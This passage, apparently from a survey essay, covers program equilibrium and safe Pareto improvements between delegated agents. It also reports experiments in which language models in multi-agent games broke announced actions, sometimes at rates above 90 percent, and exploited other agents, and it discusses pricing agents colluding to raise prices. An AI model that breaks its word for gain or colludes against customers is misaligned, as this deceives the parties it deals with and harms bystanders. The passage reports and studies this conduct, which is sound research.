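This argument works for programs with quite different source code, but it assumes that they search long enough for a proof. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and a real program has to stop searching at some point. If it stops too early, it defects against a partner that would have cooperated. This is likely to happen when the partner is a neural network with billions of weights, since a proof about its behavior would be extremely long, if one could be found at all.

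All three methods also assume that the program each owner shows is the one that plays. An owner could show one program and run another, so the owners need a way to ensure the programs match, such as having an operator they both trust run them.

### Improvements that need no forecast

Owners can agree that an outcome would be a disaster and still refuse a contract because, like the drivers in Chicken, they have conflicting expectations about what would happen without one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that don't depend on such expectations. Each owner has a delegate, human or software, who plays the game for her. In a safe Pareto improvement, the owners change the delegates' instructions so that no owner can end up worse off than if the delegates had played the original game.

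In the main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia want the same oil-rich desert. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, because a country without one is open to invasion, so delegates with ordinary instructions always raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

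The owners instead give their delegates two instructions. The delegates may not raise an army, and they must treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were as bad as the war. Every outcome of the original game then has a counterpart:

| The delegates' choices | With armies | Under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| both demand | war | a clash without a war |
| only Aliceland demands | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
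| only Bobbesia demands | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| both refrain | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The argument that this is safe depends on two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Under these assumptions, the delegates treat the new game like the old one with armies, so they clash in the new game exactly when they would have gone to war in the old one. The owners don't need to know how often that would happen.

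The delegates must treat a clash as a real loss, even though it is harmless. If they knew it was harmless, they might demand the desert more often, and a country that would have won it unopposed could end up worse off under the agreement. A human delegate will try to avoid a clash if his pay depends on it, and an owner can write the same aim into a program's objective.

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that people may respond to the names of options and to their context, which the second assumption excludes. They answer that relevant context belongs in the description of the game. The first assumption also fails if the delegates can make binding commitments of their own.

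Each owner's instructions must depend on the other's. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbor. A program can do this by playing the altered game if the other program is a copy and demanding the desert with an army if it isn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can arise in a program equilibrium if the original play gives each owner at least what the others cannot prevent her from getting.

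This program again requires an exact copy. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use programs that can renegotiate to replace a wasteful result with one that is better for everyone. Under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can do this. Under similar conditions, each player who does the best they can given their beliefs gets at least the lowest payoff they could get in a Pareto-optimal outcome. The players don't need to agree on a particular improvement beforehand. In the version of Chicken with payoffs of (6, 6), (2, 7), (7, 2) and (0, 0), this guarantees each driver at least 2, which rules out the crash. A driver who yields to one who dares also gets 2, and DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more.

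*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on promises whose breach the other side can detect by watching the game, so its approach would suit agents whose code is secret or too complicated to read.

### The cost of finding an improvement

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an improvement of the first kind is NP-complete, even with two players. The hard part is matching every outcome the delegates might reach with one that is at least as good for all the owners, while keeping the structure of the game. This is like looking for a copy of one network inside a larger one. The result extends to game trees, because an algorithm can quickly turn any two-player payoff table into a tree.

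If the players have *m* actions in total, and *l* remain after removing those that a delegate would never choose, the search takes at most on the order of *mˡ* steps. In the desert game, *m* is 8 and *l* is 4, so *mˡ* is 4,096. If 15 of 30 actions remain, *mˡ* is about 10²².

The problem becomes easy if the delegates choose between meaningless tokens, and the owners decide in advance which outcome, or lottery over outcomes, each combination of tokens will produce. For example, the delegates can play "demand" and "refrain" as usual, but if both choose "demand", both countries refrain and get 1 each. Linear programs can determine in polynomial time whether such an improvement exists. However, the extra coordination could change what the outcomes are worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that drivers in Chicken win admiration for taking a grave risk, and they would win little for taking it only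 with tokens.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let the players pay each other. In their asymmetric version of Chicken, an agreement with payments changes the game as follows:

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| both dare | (−9, −9) | (−6, −9) |
| only player 1 dares | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |
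| only player 2 dares | (1, 5) | (2, 5) |
| both swerve | (3, 3) | (3.6, 3) |

Player 1's new payoff is always 0.8 times the old one plus 1.2. This leaves her preferences between options unchanged, even when chance is involved, so she should play as before. If the tokens show that only player 2 dares, the players carry out the outcome worth (6, 1) and player 1 pays him 4, leaving payoffs of (2, 5).

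Linear programs find such agreements in polynomial time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Tokens with payments produced improvements much more often than the 2021 method.

These agreements are safe but not necessarily fair. Player 2 gains nothing in the table above, and no agreement of this type can give him more in this game. The owners must also produce payoffs totaling −15 when both tokens are "dare", because a milder result could change how the delegates play. In the robbery game, where the selfish solution is (3, 1), no improvement exists because the robber does worse in every other outcome.

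### Cooperation between language models

Many artificial agents now run on language models, but none of the experiments below shows a model computing any of these solutions. Partners can learn very little about how a model will act by reading its weights, so they have to rely on its past behavior and announcements.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had separate copies of Google's Gemini Pro play repeated games, citing the documentation for version 3.1. In one game, two agents each choose a quantity and get

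payoff = own quantity × (15 − total quantity)

In the selfish equilibrium, each agent chooses a quantity of 5 and gets 25. If each chooses 3.75, they each get about 28.1. The agents began at 5, one of them cut its quantity to 4 in round 2, and by round 5 both had reached 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent's partner raise its quantity in round 6, the agent retaliated by choosing 5, then returned to 3.75 after the partner made a large cut.

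Cooperation faded near the end of the game. In round 9, one agent chose 4.5 while the other stayed at 3.75, and the first agent earned about 30.4. By the last round cooperation had disappeared, and an agent chose 5.25, the best reply to a partner choosing 4.5. Strict backward induction would have prevented cooperation from the first round, so the models didn't follow it fully. But an agent that repays its partner only while future rounds remain would keep the $300 in a single trust game.

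The evidence for cooperation is limited. Yao and colleagues report only a few runs. In their second game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, they prompted the agents to aim for low bids and punish partners who exploited them. Agents instructed to consider only the current round played the selfish equilibrium. In larger groups, cooperation broke down when agents could see only the total of everyone's choices, although that was all they needed to calculate their payoffs.

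### Promises between language models

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models take the actions they announce. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, with groups of five agents and ten rounds per game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose an action. The experiment ran 20 trials for each of 126 combinations of game and group.

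In groups made up of a single model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol) |

In the cases with the most broken announcements, the private plan had already described the deviation more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements in that game matched such a plan. The plans are text that the models wrote, so they may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

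An agent can break its word without hurting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and their average payoff was 2.99. Groups of GPT agents broke their word about as often, but they did it by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one, and each agent got 2.00.

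In mixed groups, some agents exploited others, which is a risk that designers have to worry about. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The Llama agent ordered the cheap meal when the others said they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. It did even worse when it heard all the other announcements first. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, but they were much smaller in the other games.

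Honesty didn't lead to cooperation either. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents, nearly all the first announcements were false. Within a few rounds, the agents were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive meal, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2.00, although each would have received 3.00 if everyone had ordered the cheap meal. The prompts told each agent to maximize its own outcome, so the experiment measures how these models behave when their owners want profit. Later models may behave differently.

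### Training a model on moral rewards

A developer can try to change how an agent plays by training it. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One of their moral rewards penalized the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Another was the sum of both players' payoffs. The model learned moral strategies from these rewards, and could also unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Some of the strategies carried over to several other games.

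Those games were also small tables in which two players choose at the same time, so the result is weak evidence about game trees or amounts of money. The choice of reward also matters. A penalty for defecting against a cooperator is close to a duty not to betray trust. But a reward for the players' total payoff, like limited trust, would give player 2 no reason to repay in the small trust game. The large differences between games in the experiment by Shi and colleagues are another reason to test a trained model on each new type of game.

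### People outside the game

Successful cooperation between agents can harm people who are not players. Suppose the two agents in the quantity game are firms, and the price is 15 minus the total quantity they sell. When they cut the total from 10 to 7.5, the price rises from 5 to 7.5. The customers' benefit, measured as what they were willing to pay minus what they do pay, is half the square of the total quantity, so it falls from 50 to about 28.1. The firms together gain 6.25, and the customers lose about 21.9.

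Yao and colleagues count only the agents' payoffs when they describe cooperation as the social optimum. They also cite Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) on collusion between language models as evidence that interacting agents can raise prices above the competitive level.

Program equilibrium could make such collusion harder to break up. Two pricing programs that recognize each other's code can keep prices high without a contract or messages, and each can punish the other for cutting prices. But a regulator with access to the code could read the rule that punishes price cuts, and so learn more than investigators usually can about an unspoken understanding between people.

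A designer can include the customers as a third player with no moves. The firms' agreement is then no longer a Pareto improvement, and it lowers the total payoff from 100 to about 84.4. But as with the bystander in the trust procedure, giving every affected person a veto would block too many agreements. For example, two delivery companies could not agree to share vans if a gas station would lose a few sales.

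Sauerberg and Oesterheld deliberately bring in an outsider. In a symmetric version of Chicken, the payoffs total −18 if both players dare and 6 otherwise. Tokens determine how much each player gets, but the players always carry out an outcome with a total of 6. This leaves 24 to spare if both tokens are "dare", and the players sell the right to that money in advance. A buyer who expects each player to dare one time in six should pay up to 24 × 1/36, or about 67 cents if the payoffs are in dollars. The players are sure to gain, but the buyer usually loses the purchase price.

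The researchers see no problem in this, because an outsider starts with no stake in the game and has no control over it, and so doesn't face the players' incentive problems. The buyer also chooses to take the bet, whereas a cartel's customers haven't chosen to be involved and may not know that the programs setting their prices have an agreement.
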